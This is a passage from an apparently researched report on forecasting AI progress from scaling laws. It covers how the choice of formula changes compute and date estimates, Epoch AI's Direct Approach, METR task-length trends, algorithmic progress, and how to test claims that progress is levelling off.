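The choice of formula directly affects the conversion from loss to compute, and also the step before it if the forecaster converts loss into accuracy with another fitted curve. It doesn't affect how fast budgets grow or chips improve, but it determines how much an error in the target loss changes the compute estimate. In the five-run example, suppose the forecaster sets the target loss at 1.9 when 2.0 would have been enough. This error roughly doubles the estimate under the pure power law, but multiplies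 it by 32 on the true curve.

### From a ratio to a number of years

Let S be the spread in compute to target, the highest estimate divided by the lowest. If the compute available for a training run grows g-fold a year, the gap t between the two dates satisfies g^t = S, so

t = ln(S) / ln(g).

Today's compute does not appear in the formula, so a forecaster who is wrong about it shifts both dates without changing the gap between them.

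The 250-fold spread from the example equals 4.0 years of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. The latest published rate is fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The table converts four spreads from earlier sections into years. Its 2.5-fold column uses the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing.

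| Spread in compute | 2.5-fold growth | 4-fold | 5-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (example, loss 2.1) | 1.7 years | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 14 (narrowest real ladder) | 2.9 years | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 146 (widest real ladder) | 5.4 years | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 250 (example, loss 1.9) | 6.0 years | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Delphi's forecast had an error in loss equivalent to about 9 per cent of its compute, or roughly three weeks by the same conversion.

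Fivefold growth a year will probably not last, for two reasons. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year. The leading laboratories' compute has also been growing faster than the world's stock of chips, which can continue only until they hold a large share of that stock. After that, as Epoch AI points out, their growth depends on total chip production.

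If compute growth slows after the low estimate is reached, the high estimate takes longer to reach. Suppose the low estimate is within reach today and compute grows fivefold a year for two years, then 2.5-fold a year. Covering the 250-fold spread would then take 4.5 years, compared with 3.4 if fivefold growth continued. A buyer with a fixed budget would need about 14 years, because chip performance per dollar rises only 1.49-fold a year. Most of the growth at the frontier comes from higher spending, and the cost of training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

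### The Direct Approach

The best-known attempt to run the whole chain from a scaling law to a date is Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023. Its target was transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out the method. (Besiroglu later led the refit of the Chinchilla law.)

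The forecast rests on the assumption that if an expert can't tell a model's output from that of the people it imitates, the model must be at least as competent as they are. A model can also be competent without imitating people well, as when a program plays Go extremely well in an obviously inhuman style. The compute needed for perfect imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

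In information theory, a language model's loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, plus a term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. That term is also the average evidence, in log-odds per token, that an ideal judge gains about whether a person or the model wrote the text. If the fitted floor E equals the entropy, the term equals the gap L − E.

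Suppose the judge starts at even odds and reads until 90 per cent sure. That means odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in log-odds. One time in ten the judge stops at the wrong answer, so the average evidence at the end is 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.76. The number of tokens the judge needs is then

k ≈ 1.76 / (L − E).

For a model like Chinchilla, with a gap of about 0.23, an ideal judge needs about eight tokens. People need more, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a slowdown factor. Epoch AI later used a factor of 53, the median from an internal poll, which raises the requirement from eight tokens to about 400.

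The forecaster must then decide what length of text has to pass as human-written. Epoch AI based its choice on the length of a scientific paper, using a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens with a logarithmic midpoint of about 21,000. For a 21,000-token text to pass a human judge, the model needs a gap of 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0044, which is 52 times smaller than Chinchilla's. In Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the gap shrinks as the 0.154th power of compute at the best split between model size and data. Their published constants give about 10^35 operations for a gap this small. This is about 200 million times the largest known training run, and more than 13 orders of magnitude past the largest compute budget in their ladder.

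Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 operations, cutting every distance from that point by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale. This turns 10^35 into about 10^32. It combined the result with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57 per cent chance by 2030. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. In May 2023 the default settings had given a median of 2036. The changes that Epoch AI logged after that included faster growth in investment and faster algorithmic progress, but none concerned the scaling law.

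Sempere, who reviewed the method for Epoch AI, described its output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. Epoch AI presented the dates as an illustration of where the trends lead, not as its considered view, and switched off the interactive version in March 2024.

### What another floor or exponent does to the answer

The choice of floor affects the Direct Approach's forecast, even though the method uses only the gap between the loss and the floor, because a fit with a different floor also has different exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla runs has a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and its gap shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.178. With the same judge and the same length of text, the compute estimate falls from about 10^35 to about 3 × 10^32 operations. The two estimates differ by a factor of 400,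 or 3.7 years at fivefold annual growth in compute, although both come from fitting the same formula to largely the same runs.

In the Direct Approach, a higher floor lowers the compute forecast. The target rises with the floor, and the steeper exponent that comes with a higher floor means less compute is needed to reach it. In the five-run example, a higher floor made the target unreachable because the target was a fixed loss.

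Liu explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss doubles the length of text a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a human's. Under each fitted law, every such doubling multiplies the required compute by a fixed factor set by the exponent, so differences between the fitted exponents matter more as the text gets longer.

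| Fitted law | Compute exponent of the gap | Compute to double the length of text | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 0.178 | 49 times | 2.4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 90 times | 2.8 |
| Additive form, Farseer runs | 0.13 | 200 times | 3.3 |
| Coupled form, Farseer runs | 0.07 | 20,000 times | 6.2 |

The last two rows are the fits by Videau and colleagues, who think the coupled form's near-zero floor is an artefact of runs too small for the loss to flatten. The Direct Approach needs the floor to equal the true entropy of the text. With a near-zero floor, it would count almost the whole loss as evidence against the model, including the part that comes from the text's unpredictability. Fitting runs of different sizes gives a poor estimate of the floor.

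Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the formula and its constants may be wrong, but they consider the required length of text a larger uncertainty. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, compute rises as about the 6.5th power of k divided by the slowdown, so the range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens covers 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The refit reduces this to 11.5, and the coupled exponent of 0.07 would stretch it to 29. The required length is therefore the larger source of uncertainty here, but the formula determines how much that uncertainty widens the compute forecast.

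Epoch AI did try to include uncertainty in the law. It gave each constant its own normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both exponents, and the description mentions no correlation between the constants. This is not the same as drawing from the tied fits. Raising the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.33 and changing nothing else lowers the predicted loss of a run on 10^11 tokens by about 0.25, or 11 per cent, so the resulting law misses the very runs it is supposed to describe. It also lowers the Direct Approach's answer about 700-fold. (The published description also lists A as 306, where Hoffmann and colleagues have 406. If the simulation used the lower number, it more than halved the estimate.)

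### Reading capability off the loss

More recent work links loss to capability by observation instead of using a judge. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of held-out text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

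The date when the loss reaches that window depends on which trend it follows. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight segments to the series. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Starting from 0.76, it would reach the window in about five to six months at the later rate, or in 2.7 to 3.6 years at the earlier one.

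Which slope to extend depends on why the series broke. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the steep segment is a one-off. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible.

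The step from result to loss is also unreliable. Mowshowitz says that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, have almost the same pretraining loss. The later model is far more capable, which Mowshowitz credits to the training that follows pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says more generally that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Two models with equal loss can therefore have very different abilities, whichever scaling law predicted the loss.

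### Rival trends for the length of tasks

Forecasters of task length face the same choice of formula, with calendar time in place of compute. METR's time horizon is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that a model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports both a doubling every 7 months, METR's original estimate, and one about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024. A hundredfold increase in the horizon would take 3.9 years at the first rate and 1.9 at the second. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that if the horizon doubled every month after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 87 hours would become about 11,000 in seven months, which the author considers unlikely. With the other two doubling times, it would reach 174 or 348 hours in the same period. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds another candidate, growth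 faster than any fixed doubling time. Many expect this because the skills a model needs for a task of several weeks should also work for one of several months.

A change in trend on one measure of capability may not appear on another, so a forecast based on a single measure can be overconfident. Epoch AI compared a straight line with a trend that changes slope on four measures, and three showed an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. A straight line fitted best on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not targeted this kind of test, which allows five attempts and no outside tools.

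### When the recipe changes

Every ladder uses a fixed recipe, but recipes at the frontier keep improving. Epoch AI defines this progress as a reduction, through better algorithms or data, in the training compute needed for the same capability. In the simplest case, each operation under a new recipe is worth m operations under the old one. The compute that each tied formula predicts for reaching the target then falls by a factor of m, so the spread between the formulas, as a ratio, stays the same.

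The spread corresponds to fewer years of growth in effective compute, though, because effective compute grows faster than physical compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. With fivefold growth in physical compute, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, so the 250-fold spread corresponds to 1.6 years instead of 3.4. This is probably too short for a target defined by loss, because an estimate based on benchmarks also counts improvements in later training, which don't change the pretraining loss.

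The simplest case may also be wrong, because an algorithm's benefit can grow with compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of an algorithm worth 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. If the benefit grows steadily between those points, effective compute rises as the 1.11th power of physical compute, and a compute exponent of 0.20 becomes 0.22. The curve is then steeper as well as shifted, so the old fit would be wrong even after a constant correction for efficiency. A laboratory that tested the algorithm only on small runs would see a gain of 10 per cent and might well drop it. In a real case described by Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the innovations that helped it most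 work best at scale.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the training recipe can matter a great deal. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, a fifth of the compute used in the largest known run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 paper, said compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders had assumed, though it remains essential to research.

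### When the form is the largest uncertainty

The choice of formula matters most when a laboratory has a settled recipe, a target loss not far above the floor, and a planned run at least 100 times larger than anything on the ladder. It is then the most uncertain part of the forecast, by a factor of 14 to 146 in Mlodozeniec and Frei's results on real ladders. The choice matters much less for a target well above the floor. The 4.6-fold spread at a loss of 2.1 is smaller than the gain from one year of algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' rate.

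Over several years, uncertainty about algorithmic progress grows to match the spread between scaling-law forms. Epoch AI's 2023 model used an interval for algorithmic progress of about 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year, taken from computer vision. The two ends move apart 3.4-fold each year, so they differ by a factor of 14 after a little over two years and 250 after four and a half. These crossing points are rough because the spread between forms also grows with distance, but a forecast for the 2030s that varies only the scaling law leaves out at least half of the uncertainty. If the target is a capability such as passing for a scientist, the choice of target can affect the forecast more than everything else, as it did in the Direct Approach.

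### What to report

A forecast should show how much of it comes from the runs and how much from the formula. The table is a template filled in for the five-run example, with noise of 0.3 per cent.

| Entry | Five-run example |
|---|---|
| Target and recipe | Loss of 2.1, with the recipe unchanged |
| Rule for a tie | Sum of squared errors, in units of the noise, below 11.1 |
| Tied forms | Broken power law, and offset power laws with floors from 1.5 to 2.0 |
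| Rejected forms | Pure power law |
| Range at the target | 780 to 17,000 units, a factor of 22 |
| Distance past the data | 8 to 170 times the largest run |
| Range in years | 1.9 at fivefold growth (1.7 at sixfold, 2.2 at fourfold) |
| Run that would narrow it | 1,000 units, where the tied fits predict losses from 2.07 to 2.21 |

The target should be chosen as carefully as the fits. If it were 2.0 instead of 2.1, the offset law with a floor of 2.0, which passes the tie test, would never reach it. The range should then be reported as "1,900 units to never". Forecasts that progress will stop often start from such a result, so readers should be able to see that the other tied fits do reach the target.

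A confidence band around a single curve can't replace the list of formulas that fit the runs about equally well. Zhao and Ren note that their forecast band assumes a known floor and a true power law. Forecasters who publish a band should state its assumptions and show the range of forecasts from the different formulas next to it.

The last row of the table shows funders which run would make the forecast more certain. A loss near 2.07 would favour the broken law and an estimate of about 780 units for the target, while a loss near 2.21 would point to about 17,000.

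## Judging a claim that progress is levelling off

People who predict that AI progress is about to stop usually point to a flattening curve. They use "plateau" for at least four different claims about such a curve, each of which needs its own evidence. Only two of these claims imply that gains will run out.

### Four claims that go by the name of plateau

The weakest version of the claim is that each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Every power law implies this, including the pure power law, which never levels off. Under the pure law fitted to the five invented runs, going from 100 to 1,000 units lowers the loss by 0.33, and the next 9,000 units lower it by 0.28. The gain per unit of compute shrinks about 12-fold with every tenfold increase in scale. This matters to anyone paying for the compute, but it has been true since the first scaling laws, so it can't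 show that anything has changed.

A stronger claim is that the exponent has dropped at a break. Beyond the break, each tenfold increase in compute still lowers the loss, but by a smaller percentage than before. A shallower slope among the largest runs isn't enough to show this, because any curve with a floor also gets shallower. In the five-run example, a power law with a break fitted the runs to within 0.4 per cent, although the curve that produced them has no break. Showing a break takes several runs with a steady slope on each side of it, and a smooth curve with a floor must miss those runs by more than the noise.

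Almost everyone accepts that the loss on ordinary text has a floor above zero, but they disagree about how high it is. Settling that takes runs whose loss is already close to the floor. Henighan and colleagues had such runs for images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, but not for language.

Accuracy can't pass 100 per cent, so a claim that progress is levelling off is only worth debating if it predicts a lower ceiling. Runs can support that claim only if they are past the halfway point of the rise, because before then curves with ceilings of 40 and 100 per cent can fit the same scores. The ceiling also applies only to the test used, and errors in that test's reference answers may cause it.

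### The height of a floor depends on the formula

Videau and colleagues fitted the additive and coupled forms to four sets of runs with the same optimiser, so the two floors in each row below differ because of the form. The "cheap edges" are fits to only the smallest models and the shortest runs.

| Runs | Floor, additive form | Floor, coupled form |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | 0.45 | 0.03 |
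| Farseer, cheap edges | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| SK-Grid, full grid | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| SK-Grid, cheap edges | 2.16 | 1.18 |
| Chinchilla | 1.91 | 1.85 |
| Code, full grid | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Code, cheap edges | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The coupled formula, fitted to the Farseer runs, gives a loss floor of almost zero. Videau and colleagues don't take this as proof that there is no floor, because a floor and a slowly shrinking part of the loss are too alike to tell apart in runs this small. For the same reason, the additive fit is not evidence that the floor is at 0.45.

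The additive floor is also higher when fitted to the low-compute edges than to the full grid in all three cases. A true floor would stay the same as larger runs were added to the fit. On SK-Grid, the largest runs fell below the additive floor of 2.16 fitted to the low-compute edges. The coupled fit to the full grid, which predicted the three largest runs to within 0.7 per cent on average, implies that they reached losses of about 2.1.

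The two forms nearly agree on the Chinchilla runs, but the estimated floor in the additive form has changed from fit to fit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82, and the latest fit gives 1.91. That fit uses 245 runs, probably including the five outliers that had raised Besiroglu and colleagues' own estimate to 1.89.

### Code: a floor of 0.22, 0.65 or nothing

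The widest disagreement is over models trained on source code. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted two formulas to 117 runs. The additive form has a floor of 0.22 and an average error of 1.03 per cent. The nine-constant form introduced with the Farseer runs has a floor of practically zero (8 × 10^−7) and an average error of 0.82 per cent. Videau and colleagues, also with 117 code runs, got the 0.65 and 0.60 in the table.

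The two papers almost certainly use the same runs. Both report nine model sizes, from 201 million to 3.18 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens. (The abstract by Luo and colleagues gives a top size of 3.8 billion, probably a misprint.) Videau and colleagues count 20 token budgets, and multiplying each run's batch size by its number of steps also gives 20 different totals. The published list of runs has only 13 budgets, but the batch size changes slightly between models.

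The losses can't be the same, though. Luo and colleagues measured losses of 0.254 to 0.259 on three test runs that took more compute than any run in the fit. No loss can lie below its floor, so floors of 0.60 and 0.65 must belong to another measurement. Luo and colleagues measured loss on 6.3 million tokens of a private codebase. Videau and colleagues refer readers to the original papers for details of the data, and may have fitted losses from a different held-out text. A change of units probably doesn't explain the gap, because it would multiply the floor, A and B by the same factor, whereas they differ by factors of about 3, 3 and 7 between the two additive fits. This check is only rough, since A and B are poorly determined. Readers can therefore compare floors only within each paper.

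Even the ranking of the formulas reverses. On held-out runs inside the grid, Videau and colleagues found average errors of 0.28 per cent for the additive form, 0.24 per cent for the coupled form and 0.89 per cent for the nine-constant form.

Luo and colleagues suggest that their near-zero floor may mean scaling has no theoretical limit. They argue that a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a corpus, so the corpus contains only one possible next token for it, leaving no uncertainty. This is true of text the model has already seen, but the loss in a scaling law is measured on new text, where more than one next token may be possible because, for example, a programmer could have chosen another variable name.

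The formula also gives implausible results outside the fitted range. With the published constants, it predicts a loss below 0.1 for a model with a trillion parameters, about 300 times the largest in the fit, even if the model trains on a single token. A floor that depends on the formula's behaviour at that scale is not reliable evidence about code.

Even so, the additive floor is probably too high. The three test runs each took about twice the compute of the largest fitted run, and the additive form overestimated the loss on all of them, by 1.7 to 3.5 per cent. The nine-constant form was off by about 1 per cent at most. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on one pass through Luo and colleagues' 896 billion tokens of code could settle the matter, though it would take around 50 times the compute of each test run. For that run, the nine-constant form predicts a loss of about 0.21, which is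 below the additive floor, and the additive form predicts 0.24.

### Two claims about pretraining

Soon after Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling law in 2022, some readers compared its predictions at large scale with those of the pure power law of Kaplan and colleagues. At 10^26 operations, the older law predicts a loss of about 1.3, while the newer one predicts about 1.8, only 0.1 above its floor. (The comparison is rough because the two teams measured loss on different text.) Levelling off was a fair reading of the formulas, but it rested on one form fitted to runs several thousand times smaller than 10^26 operations. Refits have since moved the floor, in one case from 1.69 to 1.82, without anyone training a larger model. OpenAI's pretraining loss has meanwhile fallen from 0.99 to 0.76, but it was measured on the company's own held-out text, so it can't be compared with either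 floor.

Models could keep getting more useful even if a formula correctly predicted a floor under the loss. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* illustrates this with a task of 1,000 steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes the task 37 per cent of the time, and one that is right 99.99 per cent of the time completes it 90 per cent of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that one error ruins the result. Models can often recover from mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but a tiny improvement per token can still matter a great deal over a long task.

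In November 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* started a round of stories about diminishing returns from pretraining. The evidence was unnamed sources' accounts of Orion, OpenAI's next model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the improvement from GPT-4 to Orion was notably smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion was not consistently better at programming. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that, according to anonymous staff, Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training.

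The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The original headline was about slower improvement, but The Decoder wrote that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling". By 26 November, Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, saw mounting evidence that the era of explosive growth might be ending.

None of these accounts compares the improvement with the compute behind it, so readers can't tell a bend in the curve from the shrinking gains that every power law implies. Suppose GPT-4 had used 100 times the compute of GPT-3, and Orion 10 times that of GPT-4. On the pure law from the five-run example, the first step would lower the loss by 26 per cent and the second by 14 per cent, even though the law stayed the same. The report about the first quarter of training is also hard to interpret, because developers usually lower the learning rate until the last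 step, which leaves an unfinished run with a higher loss than a finished run of the same length.

The claim that pretraining had slowed held up well, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell until February 2026. But the wider claim about AI progress failed. Progress on most of the capability measures Epoch AI examined sped up around when reasoning models arrived, and METR's time horizon has since doubled about twice as fast as METR first estimated. Much of that improvement came from training after pretraining, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

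The pretraining loss stayed nearly flat, then began to fall about seven times faster. If gw is right that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, the loss was nearly flat because compute was, and the scaling curve had not bent.

### A straight line is weak evidence too

It is also a mistake to conclude from a straight line on log-log axes that gains will continue along it. Suppose five runs of the same sizes as before, from 1 to 100 units, lie exactly on the pure power law L = 3.162 × C^(−0.0663). An offset law with a floor of 1.2 still fits them to within about 0.5 per cent. If the noise is 0.3 per cent, the offset law passes the tie test, because its sum of squared errors is 8.5 and the limit is 11.1. A floor of 1.5 fails, so the straight line does limit how high the floor can be. But at 100,000 units the pure law predicts a loss of 1.47, while the law with a floor of 1.2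 predicts 1.70. Reaching a loss of 1.5 takes 77,000 units under the pure law and about 7 million under the offset law.

Interconnects makes a moderately optimistic case that loss will keep falling for a couple more orders of magnitude of compute. It argues that a sudden break is very unlikely, that any bend would be gradual, and that leading laboratories "surely" ran experiments at very large scale before paying for new data centres. Delphi's accurate forecast across a 300-fold gap in compute supports this kind of expectation. But the essay has no results from those experiments, and smaller runs can't rule out a break at larger scale. It is careful to leave open which new abilities a lower loss will bring, a question many optimistic forecasts skip.

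Straight lines have also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and gets rewards for right answers. Meta reported in 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how far such lines can be trusted in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and separately an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to the first 200 steps of each run. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute.

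Up to step 200 the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mathematics-and-code run levelled off and the line's predictions for it became increasingly too high. For the mathematics-and-code run on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, the line predicts a score of 55 per cent at step 350 and the S-shaped curve predicts 46 per cent. The line would reach 100 per cent at about step 9,700, some 50 times the length of the fitted run, and then rise to impossible scores. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas closely approximate the same training process over a short enough stretch.

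### Five questions to ask in order

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report the most thoroughly tested of these claimed ceilings in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours levelled off at 64.5 per cent of held-out problems solved. This result is a good test case for the questions that follow.

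If a fitted curve bends only outside the range of the data, the claim that progress is levelling off rests on the formula, and there is no need to go further. Here the curve reaches half its total gain at about 10,900 GPU-hours and 93 per cent by 50,000, so the flattening had already happened. In the mathematics run by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, the fit to a programming test has its halfway point beyond a million GPU-hours, so its ceiling is a guess. Luo and colleagues' finding that mixing ordinary prose into the training data helps small code models but flattens the curve sooner has a similar problem. The clearest advantage for prose appears on fitted curves for models of 31.6 million parameters, but the smallest model they trained had 201 million.

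A claim that progress is levelling off is weaker if a fit with no floor, or with a ceiling of 100 per cent, does about as well. Khatri and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a power law that approaches a ceiling. The power law gave a ceiling of 100 per cent when fitted to the runs from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 74 per cent when the fit started at 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5 per cent both times, which they take as a reason to prefer it. But they searched for the S-shaped curve's ceiling only between 45 and 80 per cent, so the search could not have returned 100. The evidence for the lower ceiling is that the second half of the run followed the S-shaped curve closely.

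Cheng and colleagues' fitted ceilings are much less certain. These are the percentages for their mathematics-and-code run, with compute measured first in GPU-hours and then in training steps.

| Test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, GPU-hours | Ceiling, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 31.4 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
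| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 72.1 | 76.2 | 74.0 |

On the programming test, changing the unit of compute moves the fitted ceiling by more than 10 points, which changes whether the model appears to have nearly finished improving. On AIME 2024, one of the fitted ceilings is below the score the model had already reached. For the run trained on mathematics alone, the best-fitting ceiling on MATH500 is 100 per cent in either unit.

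A claim that progress is levelling off depends on whether the training recipe stayed the same, because Khatri and colleagues found that different recipes have different ceilings. In an early version of their method, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, so a rounding problem had looked like a limit on what the model could learn. In their finished recipe, the same change made no difference beyond the margin of error of about 2 points. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 per cent, and so did using a larger batch of problems at each step. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a fitted ceiling of 71 per cent and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the compute. The 64.5 per cent ceiling therefore applies only to the smaller model trained with a particular recipe.

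Some training recipes fail before they reach any ceiling. When more than about a tenth of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit, training usually became unstable and scores fell. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken this for saturation.

Gains can slow because a metric is near its limit. At 88 per cent on MATH500, a model has at most 12 points left to gain, so slower gains there reflect the test's limit more than the model's. The 64.5 per cent score leaves more room for improvement, but it comes from 1,000 problems held back from the same collection as the training problems, and results on other tests can differ. With small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on outside tests stop rising early while the score on the held-back problems was still improving, so a claim based on either measure alone would have been misleading.

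A claim that progress is levelling off can be judged by asking which run would refute it. Results between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours could have refuted the reinforcement-learning ceiling but did not. Any run on the same text that ends below a proposed loss floor refutes that floor, as the largest SK-Grid runs did. For the five runs on a straight line, one more run at 1,000 units would be enough to test the claim, because the pure law predicts a loss of 2.00 there and the law with a floor of 1.2 predicts 2.07, a gap ten times the noise. The press reports of 2024 did not identify any such run. A test would have needed Orion's compute and its finished loss on the same text as GPT-4's, and the commentators who declared a ceiling had neither figure.
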